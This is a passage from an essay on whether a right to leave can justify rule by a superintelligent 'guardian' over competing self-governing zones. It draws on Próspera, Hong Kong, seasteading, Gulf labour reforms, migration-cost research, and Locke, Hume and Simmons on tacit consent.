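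Critics and supporters of the claim disagree about which side acted unfairly. The Intercept (2024) describes investors using the World Bank to impose the policies of a corrupt government that Hondurans had thrown out. The president behind the ZEDEs, Juan Orlando Hernández, was later convicted of drug trafficking in the United States. In Inside Climate News' *In Honduras, Libertarians and Legal Claims Threaten to Bankrupt a Nation*, the company's general counsel says the Castro government committed "many illegal and expropriatory acts" against people who had invested in good faith. Both complaints could be fair. A state that can cancel its promises after any election will struggle to attract investors, but voters lose much of their say if an outgoing government can prevent them from changing the law for 50 years.

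In September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled by a majority that the ZEDE amendment and law were unconstitutional. The court relied on articles of the constitution that no Congress may amend, and applied its ruling from the day the laws were passed (Sarmiento, 2026, *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para definir futuro de las ZEDE*). On this reasoning Honduras could not have given a valid 50-year guarantee, because the guarantee conflicted with older articles that could not be amended. The company had bought land and put up buildings under the 2014 ruling, which had upheld the amendment and law.

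In 2024 Castro's government withdrew Honduras from ICSID, but the Próspera case continued because the claim was already before a tribunal.

### Próspera in 2026

Nasry Asfura became president in January 2026 and reversed this policy. IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) reports that he signed the ICSID convention on 6 March to reassure investors, over the objections of Indigenous and human rights groups. Honduras ratified it in July, according to ABC Color's *Honduras formaliza su regreso a organismo de arbitraje de inversiones* (2026), and its membership took effect on 16 August.

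The arbitration has continued under the new government. In January, Honduras asked the tribunal to decide whether it had jurisdiction before hearing the rest of the case. ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026) records that the investors opposed this request. The tribunal refused it. Mealey's *Honduras’ Bid To Bifurcate $1.6B Island City Arbitration Denied By Tribunal* (2026) reports that the investors now want $1.6 billion, but a week later IISD still gave the figure as $10.8 billion.

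Próspera has kept operating. In July it announced a biotechnology partnership with a subsidiary of the German company Merck KGaA, according to La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026). In *Próspera*, an editorial for a Honduran radio station that opposes the zones, Pineda (2026) says the economic development minister signed an agreement on 17 July recognising Próspera as a go-between with international investors. Pineda objects that Próspera will promote investment at Satuyé, on the mainland coast, without consulting the Garífuna, whose territory it is.

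The office that represents Honduras in court took a much harder line. When Próspera swore in its own "civil prosecutor" in September, the office filed a criminal complaint against him and Jorge Colindres, the zone's top official, for treason and usurping public functions. Quintero (2026), in *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*, reports the office's argument that the 2024 ruling makes every appointment in the zone invalid. If Pineda's account is right, Colindres had signed the July agreement with another government office on Próspera's behalf about ten weeks earlier. El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026) reports that Próspera asked for talks the day after the state confirmed the complaint.

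The freedom to leave was of little use to people who liked living in Próspera. They had moved there for its rules, and a Honduran vote could abolish those rules. People can only choose among the zones that exist, and the framework determines which ones may exist. Most Hondurans could never afford to join Próspera, but they still had good reason to care about it if they thought it took away part of their country.

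### Hong Kong's fifty years

Hong Kong, the city that inspired Romer, also had a 50-year guarantee. Before Britain handed it to China in 1997, the two governments agreed that its way of life would stay the same until 2047. For most of the colonial period, residents could not vote for the legislature, let alone the governor. Many were refugees who had come because the colony's rules were better than the mainland's, and on that evidence exit had served them very well.

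Their children and grandchildren wanted more, and in 2019 protests over a plan to allow extradition to the mainland grew into some of the largest demonstrations in the city's history. Among other things, the protesters demanded the right to vote for the city's leader. China imposed a national security law in 2020 and later rewrote the election rules so that only approved candidates could stand. Britain opened a visa route for Hong Kongers, and more than 150,000 had used it to settle there by the end of 2024.

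Hong Kong suggests that gratitude for a good set of rules can wear off in a generation. People who had fled the mainland compared the city with what they had left behind, but those born there had not chosen it, and they compared its government with what it might become. Residents also had a particular reason to distrust their new sovereign, so Hong Kong does not show that people always come to want a vote.

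### At sea

Seasteaders hoped to avoid this dependence on a state, but the law of the sea makes that difficult. A coastal country controls the water within 12 nautical miles of its shore and has jurisdiction over artificial islands out to 200 nautical miles. Artificial islands have no territorial waters of their own. Farther out, a ship is expected to sail under some country's flag and obey that country's law. A settlement would therefore always be under some country's authority unless it ignored these rules and risked intervention by a navy.

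The Seasteading Institute first sought a government's permission, and in January 2017 it signed an agreement with French Polynesia, a French territory worried about rising seas, to study putting a floating settlement with special laws in a lagoon. Some islanders suspected that rich foreigners wanted a place to avoid tax. The agreement lapsed at the end of the year. In 2018, with local elections approaching, the territory's government made clear that it no longer felt bound by the agreement, and the settlement was never built.

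In 2019 an American, Chad Elwartowski, and his Thai partner, Supranee Thepdet, moved into a seastead, a small cabin on a floating platform about 13 miles off Phuket, just outside Thailand's territorial waters. They lived there for about two months. Thai authorities accused them of threatening the country's independence, a crime that can carry the death penalty. The couple fled before the navy arrived to tow their home away.

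In 2020, Elwartowski and his associates bought a cruise ship for about $9.5 million and renamed it *Satoshi*, after the inventor of bitcoin. They planned to moor it off Panama as a floating town of up to 2,000 people. A moored ship still has to meet the safety rules for ships, and they could not find an insurer. They gave up before any residents moved in, and the ship went back to carrying tourists.

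Some of the same people now run Ocean Builders, which makes and sells floating homes in Panama but no longer offers buyers a new government. One of its owners, Rüdiger Koch, set a world record in January 2025 by living in an undersea capsule for 120 days. He did this in Panamanian waters, with Panama's permission.

We can learn almost nothing from these failures about whether competition would make governments better, since no seastead has lasted long enough to compete. But the failures do count against Friedman's hope of starting one without any state's consent. Thailand had no obvious use for that patch of water, yet it would not tolerate a couple living there who claimed to be outside its control.

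### Freedom cities and network states

Recent projects have mostly gone back to asking governments for favours. In March 2023 Donald Trump, then running for president, proposed building up to ten "freedom cities" on federal land. After he returned to office, the Freedom Cities Coalition lobbied for them, with help from people connected to Próspera. The organisers wanted Congress to exempt the cities from many federal rules, including those on new drugs and nuclear reactors. These rules apply in every American city, and only the federal government can change them.

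In *The Network State* (2022), the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan proposed that people with a shared purpose first form an internet community, then buy land together in several places, and eventually seek recognition from existing countries. He contrasted a "51 percent democracy", in which nearly half the voters may be governed against their wishes, with a "100 percent democracy" that everyone has chosen to join. But as Nozick had seen, a person who joined happily may object to a rule made afterwards.

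So far such communities have resembled long conferences. In 2023, about 200 people spent two months in Montenegro at a gathering called Zuzalu. Srinivasan's Network School opened in 2024 in a hotel in Forest City, a half-empty development in Malaysia, with about 150 people in its first group. Members have to follow Malaysian law and need Malaysia's permission to stay. Members who are unhappy there can go home, usually to a rich country where they are still citizens.

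### The Gulf states

Far more people live without a vote in the Arab monarchies of the Persian Gulf. Foreigners make up a little over half of the roughly 60 million people in the six Gulf states, and nearly nine-tenths of the population of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Very few can ever become citizens. They cannot vote, and in most of the region they have little freedom to protest or form a union.

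Most migrants come for the pay. A construction worker from India or Nepal can earn several times what he would at home and send much of it to his family. Better-paid migrants also get low taxes, safety and good schools. Migrants keep coming in large numbers, and many renew their contracts when they could go home, so it would be condescending to assume they don't know what they are doing.

These migrants may still value a vote, however. Many expect to work in the Gulf for some years and then spend the rest of their lives in a country where they are citizens. A Filipino nurse in Dubai can even vote in Philippine elections from there. She has no say over the rules she lives under while she is in Dubai, but she would have one again if she went home. Somebody under the guardian could not regain a say by moving, because its rules would apply in every community.

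The Gulf also offers unusually good evidence on what internal exit can do. Under the sponsorship system, a migrant's right to stay depends on an employer. Until 2011, a migrant whose contract had ended generally needed his employer's permission to take another job in the UAE. Without it he had to leave the country for at least six months, so his employer only had to offer him something better than going home.

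From January 2011, a reform let workers change jobs without permission once their contracts expired. Suresh Naidu, Yaw Nyarko and Shing-Yi Wang studied its effects in *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets* (2016), using payroll records linked to government data on contracts. A monopsony is a market with one buyer, here a single employer buying a worker's labour. Contracts expired at different times, mostly for reasons unrelated to the reform, so the researchers could compare workers whose contracts expired just before it with those whose contracts expired just after.

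Pay rose by about a tenth for workers who could change employers. More of them moved to another firm, but employers also kept more of their workers, because fewer people left the country. Suppose that out of 100 workers with expiring contracts, 20 used to go home and 2 changed firms, leaving 78 in their old jobs. If 13 go home and 5 change firms after the reform, 82 stay. (These numbers are invented, but the real ones moved in the same directions.) In the terms of Gehlbach's game, the reform raised what workers would get by leaving, so employers had to offer more to keep them, and most workers benefited without leaving their jobs.

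This is the region's best support for the idea that a guaranteed right to move improves life even for people who never use it. The right works when those they might leave need them to stay, as the building firms did. But firms also hired fewer new migrants and paid them less, presumably because they expected to have to pay them more later. The people who lost out were still in India or Bangladesh, and they had no more say in the reform than those who gained.

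The old rule applied to workers at every employer, and only the government could change it. In a world of zones, the rules about moving would be framework rules too. If the guardian let zones keep a departing resident's savings or require a year's notice, every resident would lose bargaining power at once.

### What a guardian that kept its word would change

Nearly every one of these projects was insecure because a government above it could change its mind. A trustworthy guardian would remove that problem. Próspera's future would not depend on the next election, and nobody would tow away a couple's floating house because of where it was. The guardian would be the guarantor that Romer never found, and a far stronger one than Canada. This is an advantage of the designs, and it might allow many good communities that no government today would permit.

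But the founders' behaviour suggests that they wanted more than security. They had built their plans on leaving, yet when the rules above them became a problem, they contested those rules. Próspera's owners went to arbitration and asked for talks, while their allies in Washington lobbied for a new law. This was partly because they had money tied up in land and buildings. A tenant with a laptop might just have moved. Still, they fought hardest over the rules they could not escape by moving. They also had somewhere to take their case, while under the guardian their recourse would be a petition.

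Keeping a promise can also cause problems when circumstances change. Imagine that the guardian guarantees its limit on private computing power for 50 years so that the zones can plan around it. Ten years later, engineers like Ines find a safe way to run much larger machines. The guardian would have to break its word or enforce a limit that no longer serves any purpose. Hondurans faced something like this when they voted against the ZEDEs and their country then faced a claim for compensation. Reliable rules are valuable to the people who like them, but anyone who dislikes them needs some way to get them changed.

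This evidence is thin. Apart from the Gulf and Hong Kong, these places have had a few thousand residents in total, many of whom never lived there. Those who did were mostly adventurous, well off and already convinced, so they probably enjoyed the freedom to leave more than a random group would. Hostile governments and bad luck with insurers stopped most of the projects early, which makes exit look worse than it might under a friendly guardian.

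The larger cases have different problems. Oil money pays for much of what attracts people to the Gulf, and a migrant who complains can lose his job and then his right to stay. In 2022 Qatar deported some of the workers who had blocked a road in Doha over unpaid wages. Gulf migrants may complain less than residents of the zones would, because the guardian would have nowhere to deport residents to. The people in the Gulf most like those residents may be the children of migrants, who were born there, have never lived anywhere else, and still need a visa to stay as adults. They never chose Dubai over another place, and they know the country that would take them in mainly from holidays.

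## How free would people be to move?

Tiebout's model assumes that people move freely. But moving is expensive and often painful for most people, even when nobody stops them, so the value of the guardian's guarantee depends on how many people could use it.

### How few people move

The latest United Nations count, *International Migrant Stock 2024* (UN DESA, 2025), puts the number of international migrants at 304 million, or 3.7 percent of the world's population, up from 2.9 percent in 1990. One in six of these migrants had fled war, persecution or similar dangers, and many of those went to whatever country they could reach.

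International moves have become more common but are still rare. News.at's *Jährliche weltweite Migration hat sich seit 2000 fast verdreifacht* (2026) reports a study in *Nature* estimating that about 35 million people, roughly one in 230, changed countries in 2023, up from 13 million in 2000.

Many people would like to move abroad, but immigration laws prevent them. The polling company Gallup asks adults around the world whether they would ideally like to move permanently to another country if they had the opportunity. Ray and Pugliese report in *Desire to Move Permanently to U.S. at New Low* that 15 percent said yes in 2025, or about 900 million people. They point out that wanting to move is not the same as intending to. In the European Union, 21 percent wanted to move, and more of them named Spain as their preferred destination than the United States, although most people in the EU could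 already move to Spain without a visa.

American states resemble zones more closely than countries do, because they have different taxes, schools and gun laws, and nobody needs permission to move between them. University of Arizona's *Which States Are Americans Choosing in 2024?* (2026) counts 7.1 million people who changed state in 2024, about 2 percent of the population and a million fewer than in 2022. About 20 percent of Americans changed homes each year in the 1960s, but only 11 percent did in 2024, the lowest figure since records began in 1948, according to Axios' *Arizonans were on the move last year* (2025).

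Scott Alexander raised this problem in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, asking, "What if we held an exit rights party, and nobody came?" Canada is rich and mostly English-speaking, yet hardly any Americans who dislike their government's policies move there. He thought that property, friends, family and jobs kept people rooted, so that only desperate refugees and the very rich could really leave their countries. That is an overstatement, since Filipino nurses who work in Dubai, for example, are neither. But he was right that opening a border isn't enough to get many people to cross it.

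If few people move, that could be good news, because they may like where they live. But they may also stay because leaving would be too hard, and we can't tell which from a record of who moved.

### The price of leaving home

Koşar, Ransom and van der Klaauw (2020), in *Understanding Migration Aversion using Elicited Counterfactual Choice Probabilities*, tried to find out by asking Americans about imaginary moves. They added questions to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's national survey of household heads. Each question offered a choice between staying put and moving to either of two other places. The options differed in income and a couple of other respects, such as crime or whether family lived nearby. Respondents had to assume that everything else was the same and give the percentage chance that they would choose each option. Most answered sixteen such questions.

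Someone who moves for a better job may also be moving closer to her sister, and a researcher who sees only the move cannot separate the two reasons. Koşar and colleagues could, because they decided how the places differed. If a new place differs from the present one only in income, their model comes down to

ln(chance of moving / chance of staying) = *b* × ln(new income / present income) − *k*,

where *b* measures how much a person cares about income and *k* how much she dislikes moving. She is equally likely to go or stay when the right-hand side is zero, which happens when the new income is *e*^(*k*/*b*) times the present one.

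For a person with average preferences, that multiple was about 2. A household living on $50,000 would need $100,000 to be indifferent between staying and moving somewhere just as good, even with no moving expenses. People who described themselves as mobile would need about $67,000, and those who called themselves rooted about $165,000.

Nearly a quarter of people had moving costs above $100,000, while a fifth had none or would have liked a change. These figures leave out the 12 percent who gave themselves no chance of moving in any scenario. That group also spent less time on the survey, so some may not have been reading the questions.

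Family explains part of this reluctance. The median person would give up more than 43 percent of household income to live near family. But people also wanted, on average, 62 percent more income to move a fifth of a mile, even though they could keep all their friends.

Survey answers about hypothetical moves may be unreliable, though respondents who later moved had given answers that implied lower costs. Studies of real moves usually produce much higher cost estimates. Ransom (2026), in *New Developments in Understanding Why People Do Not Move*, compares the survey's average of $54,000 with an influential estimate of $312,000. He thinks the larger figure includes things that are not costs of moving. For example, some people never hear about a good job elsewhere, and others stay because they consistently prefer their own town, not because they are trapped.

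### What a guardian could pay for

About one in eight people in the survey called themselves stuck, meaning they wanted to move but couldn't. They were more likely than the rest to blame house prices elsewhere, the cost of moving and the difficulty of getting a mortgage. A guardian could remove all these obstacles. It could also make every zone recognise a nurse's qualifications, send her medical records ahead of her, and translate for her at work until she learned the language.

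Just over half the people in the survey called themselves rooted, and money would help them less. Ransom describes Tulsa Remote, a programme that pays people who work from home $10,000 to move to Tulsa, Oklahoma. It also gives them a shared office, help finding a house and a ready-made group of other newcomers. He expects programmes that offer only money to work less well, although nobody has formally evaluated those. A guardian could run something like Tulsa Remote in every zone, but it could not make a newcomer's elderly father want to come with her, or give her neighbours who remember her as a child. Someone who thinks of herself as a fisherman's daughter from a particular island would also lose some of that identity by moving inland, however well the guardian arranged the move.

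These differences would affect how zones treat people. If moving would lower a resident's welfare by 20 units, her zone's council can make her life up to 20 units worse than it would be elsewhere before she leaves. If the council needs taxes from people who can move easily, their ability to leave gives the others some protection. But the rooted people in the survey were older than the mobile ones and more likely to own their homes, so a council that wanted more money could tax houses heavily and leave wages alone.

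### Leaving a closed community

Leaving is hardest in communities that try to isolate their members. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas thinks that a formal right to leave is enough even there. He argues that a group has authority over its members because they go along with it, and that outsiders should not interfere as long as members who no longer do so may leave. In his view, a woman who would lose her family and her livelihood by leaving is still free to leave. Kukathas knows that some groups treat their members badly, but he is more afraid of a state with the power to reform them all. A superintelligent guardian would have far more of that power than any state.

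The feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that some groups raise girls in ways that make them unable to use a right to leave. Their families may give them less schooling than their brothers, teach them to defer to men, and marry them off young. By the time a girl is old enough to leave, she may have several children, no way to earn a living, and little confidence that she could manage on her own. Because she can't leave, her complaints at home would also carry less weight, as in Clark and colleagues' game.

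The legal philosopher Leslie Green had raised a broader objection in a 1998 article, which *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (2022) describes as an influential critique of applying the market's idea of exit to cultural groups. Few people chose their religion, ethnic group or first language, and giving one up is not much like switching supermarkets. If Green is right, people have a real right of exit only if they have the means to leave and could recognise the life they would have afterwards as their own. *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’* (Fagan, 2006) also criticises relying on exit to protect people from their own groups.

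A Canadian case shows that a legal right to move can be of little practical use. The Hutterites are Christian farmers who own their property in common. Two members expelled from one colony sued for a share of its property. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada rejected their claim out of respect for the group's religious autonomy. They were legally free to live anywhere, but they had to start again with nothing. But if a colony had to pay a share to everyone who left, a few departures might force it to sell its land, and the members who wanted to stay would lose their way of life.

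The Amish give their young people more of a choice. In their later teens, many go through a period called *rumspringa*, when they can try some of what the outside world offers before deciding whether to be baptized. Someone who leaves before baptism can usually keep seeing her family, whereas the church may shun her if she leaves afterwards. Most choose baptism, but they make that choice after eight years of school, and nearly everyone they love is Amish.

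The political scientist Steven Mazie uses the Amish to argue that people who would tolerate such groups badly underestimate what a meaningful right of exit requires. He also argues that people who want to protect each member's autonomy don't appreciate how much the state would have to intervene to provide that right. Somebody would have to change what Amish children learn and whom they meet, well before the children are old enough to ask for those changes.

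### Somewhere to go

Even Kukathas thought the freedom to leave a group depended on a wider society that was open to those who left. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, but no general right to settle in another. In July 1938, when Germany was still pressing Jews to emigrate, delegates from 32 countries met in Évian, France, to discuss the refugees. Nearly all explained why their country could not take many more.

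The guardian could require every zone to admit anyone, but then zones might not stay different for long. Suppose 5,000 people found a zone without alcohol and decide its rules by vote. If 6,000 drinkers move in because the houses are cheap, they can repeal the ban, and the founders will have to start again somewhere else. But if zones may turn away anyone they like, a man with a criminal record or an expensive illness may find that none of them will have him. The guardian could perhaps let zones require newcomers to accept the local rules but forbid them to refuse people for their health or ancestry. A zone that existed to preserve a language with 900 speakers would want an exception.

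A fallback zone that took everyone, like the capital in Archipelago, would help the people whom no other zone wanted. It would also limit how badly other zones could treat residents who had nowhere else to go. Suppose life in the fallback zone would be worth 50 units to one such man, and moving there would lose him 10 units. His present zone can make his life worse until it is worth only 40, and he will still stay. If the guardian improves the fallback zone so that life there is worth 70, he will leave once his present life is worth less than 60. So the guardian's decision about how pleasant to make the fallback zone would affect people who never lived there, much as unemployment benefits affect what employers have to offer.

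### Leaving together

People who move as a group can bring friends they would otherwise leave behind. *Understanding Migration Aversion using Elicited Counterfactuals* (Ransom, 2017), an early version of the research on imaginary moves, found that people would be much more willing to move if relatives or friends could come too. A group that founds its own zone also avoids the problem of entry, since nobody else has to admit it.

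The Hutterites do this routinely. When a colony grows to about 150 people, it usually buys land elsewhere and splits in two. Half its members move, but they keep their church, their language and many of their relatives. This works well for people who want to remain Hutterites, but it would not help the two men who lost their case, because two people are too few to found a colony.

A guardian that offered land to new groups would therefore have to decide how many founders to require. If it required 1,000, then 300 deaf people who wanted a zone where everyone signed would not get one. If it required only 20, it could run out of land, or the adults of one angry family could start a zone where the only other residents were their children. Dissenters in closed communities would find it especially hard to reach any minimum, because they may be few and may not dare to ask their neighbours whether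 they agree.

New communities also need land. In the 1940s the Canadian province of Alberta began to restrict Hutterite land purchases, partly because other farmers did not want more colonies nearby. Colonies there could still split, but the law limited where the new ones could go. The provincial legislature repealed the law in 1973. Under the guardian, a group that thought the land rules were unfair would have no legislature it could persuade to change them.

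### What a real right to leave adds to the framework

To make the right to leave useful, the guardian would need rules about schooling, admission, debts, the fallback zone and land for new zones. It could not let each zone set its own, because the zones most determined to keep their members would choose the worst rules. The guardian's rules would all be framework rules, and residents would have no say in them.

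Some people would object strongly to such rules. In the late 1960s Wisconsin fined three Amish and Mennonite fathers $5 each for refusing to send their children to school after the eighth grade. The fathers believed that high school would draw the children away from their faith, and in 1972 they won their case in the US Supreme Court. Justice William Douglas dissented in part, arguing that the Court should also have considered what the children wanted. Archipelago and Tegmark's sectors would both teach every child about life elsewhere, even if their parents object. A father could not avoid the lessons by moving, and neither design gives him a court that might exempt his children.

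An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose 100 families live in zones that would end school at 14, but the guardian makes their children stay until 16. Each family loses 5 units of welfare, or 500 in total. The extra schooling lets ten of the children later leave for better lives. If each of them gains 60 units, the total gain is 600 and the rule does more good than harm. If each gains only 40, the total is 400 and the rule does more harm than good. Under these designs, the guardian would have to estimate the gain per child. Giving the parents a vote would not solve the problem either, since most of them would vote against the rule whichever number was right.

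The guardian would also have to decide what happens to people's debts when they leave a zone. In 1972 the Soviet Union began to charge emigrants for their higher education. The charge could come to several years' pay, and it fell mainly on Jews who wanted to go to Israel. The government stopped enforcing it the next year, under pressure from the United States. A zone could keep its doctors from leaving in the same way, without building a wall. But if the guardian cancelled every debt when someone crossed a border, no zone would want to pay for long medical training. The guardian might let zones recover part of the cost from a doctor's later earnings, but it would then have to decide how much.

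Each of these measures reduces *m*, the cost of moving, for some people, but it also shifts a subject such as schooling or admission from *x*, the local rules, to *g*, the framework rules. People can then escape their own zone's rules more easily, but they also face more rules that they can't escape at all. The guardian could keep the framework small by doing less, but then many of Okin's girls would stay where they were.

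### Could these rules be few and acceptable?

A defender of the zones can reply that these rules could be few and easy to accept. The guardian could list what every sixteen-year-old must know, such as how to read, that other zones exist and how to ask for a ticket, and let each zone decide how to teach it. It could also forbid zones to hold anyone for debt, and it wouldn't have to manage the zones' finances to do so. People with very different beliefs would have reason to agree to these rules. Devout parents would want an atheist zone to let a child leave if she found God, and atheists would want a devout zone to let a child leave if she lost her faith.

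Wide agreement on such things has some precedent. Every member of the United Nations except the United States has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which includes a right to education. But many countries attached reservations when they joined, and countries still disagree about what the convention requires. Governments also helped negotiate it and could refuse to ratify it, as the United States has.

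The reply works best for rules that place little burden on people who want to stay. A ban on holding people for debt and a free ticket out both seem to be rules of this kind. The reply works less well for admission and land, where even a perfectly fair guardian would have to disappoint someone. If a zone has to admit people its residents don't want, it may change for everyone who lives there, and existing zones can't use land set aside for new ones.

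Schooling is somewhere in between. A rule that every child must learn about the other zones is simple to state, and most parents might agree to it. But the lesson would also have to cover the child's own zone, including what its critics say and what happened to people who left. Parents could object to almost every line of that lesson, and whoever wrote it would be deciding how much of a real choice their children had between zones.

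## Does staying count as consent to the framework?

Suppose the guardian did all of this well, so that nearly anyone who wanted to leave a zone could. A defender of the zones might then say that residents who stay have agreed to the rules without needing a vote.

### Socrates and the laws of Athens

The argument that staying counts as consent goes back to Plato's *Crito*. In 399 BC an Athenian jury condemned Socrates to death, and his friend Crito offered to help him escape from prison. In the dialogue, Socrates refuses after imagining what the laws of Athens would tell him if they could speak. They would say that any Athenian who has grown up and seen how the city works may take his property and go wherever he likes, and that if he stays, he has made an implied contract to obey. They would add that Socrates had seventy years in which to leave. He often praised Sparta and Crete, but he left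 Athens only for military service and one trip to the games at the Isthmus. He could also have proposed banishment as his sentence at his trial.

In Plato's argument, a citizen who thought the city was wrong could leave or try to convince it, and he broke the contract only if he stayed and neither obeyed nor convinced it. The argument therefore assumes both exit and voice. Under the guardian, Ines could try to convince it that the computing limit is too strict, but she could not leave if she failed.

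In his *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke (1689) held that only a person's own consent can put him under a government, so he had to explain how people consent when they have never said so. His answer was that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or merely travels on its roads tacitly consents to its laws for as long as he does so. Once he gives up what he has there, he may join another country or help found a new one on land that nobody possesses.

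Locke thought that only an express promise makes someone a member of a country. He compared a person who merely lives there to a guest who has to follow a family's rules while he stays in their house. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, argues that for Locke people give express consent chiefly by seeking to vote, and that tacit consent is a reasonable presumption that evidence can overturn. On this reading, Ines could hardly become a full member of the world she lives in, because it has no vote for her to seek. And if she told the guardian plainly that she did not accept its authority, it could no longer presume that she did.

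### A man who wakes up at sea

In *Of the Original Contract*, the philosopher David Hume asked whether a poor peasant is really free to leave his country when he knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. He wrote that we might as well say a man on a ship freely consents to the captain's rule by staying aboard, even though he was carried on asleep and would drown if he left.

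A guardian could make it much easier for the peasant to leave. It could do less for the man on the ship, because moving between zones is like changing cabins, which gets him away from a noisy neighbour but leaves him under the same captain.

Hume also objected that living under a prince can imply consent only if a person believes the matter depends on his choice, and most people born under a government believe that they owe it obedience by birth. He then imagined a usurper who drives out the lawful king and keeps such strict order for ten or twelve years that nobody even murmurs, although his subjects hate him. When the king returns, the people cheer. If living under a ruler counts as consent, they consented to the usurper as well as to the king.

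Hume thought the truest tacit consent comes from a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws. People who move between zones do much the same. If Ines reads the seaside zone's charter, spends a month there and then moves in, she has agreed to its taxes about as clearly as she could without signing anything. A neighbour who was born there has done nothing comparable.

### When silence counts

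Could staying ever count as consent for someone born in a zone? In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, A. John Simmons (1979) begins with a case where silence clearly does count as consent. A chairman tells his board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks whether anyone objects. Nobody speaks, so they have all consented. Simmons lists five conditions that must hold for silence to count as consent.

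Suppose the guardian tried to meet them by writing to every resident on her eighteenth birthday. The letter sets out the local rules, describes the other zones and comes with a free ticket. If she is still there at nineteen, the zone will treat her as accepting its rules. The guardian could send a second letter about the framework.

| Condition | Letter about the local rules | Letter about the framework |
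|---|---|---|
| She knows that her consent is in question | Yes | Yes |
| She has a reasonable time to object, and knows how | Yes: she has a year, and can object by leaving | She has a year, but no way to refuse |
| She knows when the time is up | Yes | Yes |
| Objecting is reasonable and fairly easy | Yes, if another zone will take her | No act would count as refusing |
| Objecting would not cost her dearly | True for some people only | No act would count as refusing |

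The last condition causes the most trouble for local rules. Simmons says the board's silence would not count as consent if a member could object only by cutting off his arm, or by resigning and giving up his company benefits. It would still count if he were just nervous about speaking to the chairman. A woman who would lose her whole family by leaving a closed community would lose more than company benefits, so her staying does not show that she accepts its rules. Staying probably does show acceptance for a young man who has friends in three other zones and could leave without much loss. Many people would fall between these cases, and Simmons admits that he cannot draw the line precisely.

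The framework letter fails to obtain anyone's consent, however easily they could move. If Ines wrote back to refuse, the guardian might file her reply, but it would still enforce the computing limit against her. By contrast, when the board members keep quiet, they give the chairman a new right to change the day. If he were going to change it whatever they said, asking for objections would only be polite, and his right to change it would have to come from something other than their silence.

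A superintelligence might know that Ines's neighbour approves of the framework without asking her, but approval is not consent either. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, a summary of a 1976 article, explains that consent in the relevant sense is something a person does, whatever she feels about it. A board member who hates the idea of meeting on Tuesday but is too embarrassed to object alone has consented, while one who was asleep has not, even if she would have been delighted.

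### Staying willingly behind a locked door

*Consent by Residence* (Puryear, 2019) defends the older view and argues that critics like Simmons ask for too much. On a visit to Barbados, Puryear passed a sign saying that anyone entering the port terminal consented to a search. He went in only to reach the town and did not intend to consent to anything, but he thinks he would have had no grounds to complain if officers had searched him. He also imagines a host who announces that guests who stay past ten o'clock agree to help pay for the cleaning. A guest who hears this and then loses track of time still owes the money. For Puryear, a person consents by staying if she stays willingly and knows, or ought to know, what staying means.

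He also argues that someone can stay willingly even if she could not have left, since most philosophers think an act can be free when the person could not have done anything else. In another book, Locke gives an example that is almost the opposite of Hume's ship. Someone carries a sleeping man into a room with a friend he has longed to see, and locks the door. The man wakes up, is delighted, and stays. A contented resident might likewise stay under the framework willingly, although she cannot leave it.

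But Ines can stay willingly without agreeing to any terms. Suppose Puryear's host locks the doors at nine and announces the charge at half past nine. A guest who is enjoying herself stays past ten willingly, but she never had a chance to refuse the charge by leaving, and few of us would think she owed it. The argument also does not cover Ines if she would leave the framework given the chance. Puryear makes his case for liberal democracies, and even there he claims only that most residents have consented.

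A host can set conditions on staying because he owns the house. Nozick noticed that the members of a small community may jointly own its land and so can set rules for anyone on it, whereas a nation's citizens do not jointly own the country. Founders who had bought the land for their zone could claim a host's right, but the guardian would first have to show that it was entitled to set terms for living anywhere on Earth. People's staying could not give the guardian that right if staying counts as consent only because the guardian already has it.

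### A framework that takes no side

The framework might be justified even if nobody has consented to it. Nozick thought that people with almost any idea of a good life could support the framework, because it forces nobody's idea on anyone else. He sorted utopians into three kinds. Some are satisfied as long as a community of their own kind exists. Missionaries hope to persuade everyone to join theirs. Imperialists are willing to use force. The first two can accept the framework as common ground, but imperialists have to oppose it as long as anyone disagrees with them.

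In *The framework for utopia*, Bader reconstructs the reasoning. No arrangement can satisfy every wish, since one person may want everybody to pray and another may want nobody to. But people's wishes about their own communities can, in principle, all be satisfied at once. A minimal state rules out none of these wishes, and Bader argues that any more extensive state would rule out some. Even imperialists can run a community on their own principles, as long as they leave other communities alone. But he also points out that people choose their community and not the framework, and that every framework imposes its ideals on those who would prefer a different one.

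A limit on births seems to fail Bader's test. Some devout couples consider a large family a religious duty and want a community where couples may have eight children. A defender of the limit could reply that their choice eventually affects people outside the community. The Amish population of North America has been doubling about every twenty years, and at that rate a zone of 10,000 people would have more than 10 million in two centuries. The guardian could tell the zone to fit them all on its own land, but it has also promised them that they may leave, and other zones would then have to make room for them. The guardian might limit births, make growing zones pay for land, or let every zone become more crowded. Each of these options is harder on some ways of life than on others, so the guardian can't choose among them by being neutral.

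The ban on building a rival AI is easier to justify. A hostile AI could force its makers' way of life on everyone, so the ban resembles the one on invasion. But it is harder to justify to a group of engineers who see building thinking machines as the good life and don't want to rule anybody. The guardian would be stopping them because of the risk to others. Nozick held that people may forbid a risky activity if they compensate those whom the ban puts at a disadvantage. Ines might not get much compensation, because Nozick thought a manufacturer who had to give up his most profitable process was owed nothing if he had other profitable ones.

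### What people would agree to

Other defenders appeal to hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to if asked under fair conditions. In the best-known version, from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), people choose the principles for their society without knowing who in it they will be. Simmons treats this as a different kind of theory because it judges the quality of a government rather than anything its subjects have done. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar point with an example. Suppose he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday he learned that it was valuable. Nobody could fairly make him sell it for that price on Wednesday.

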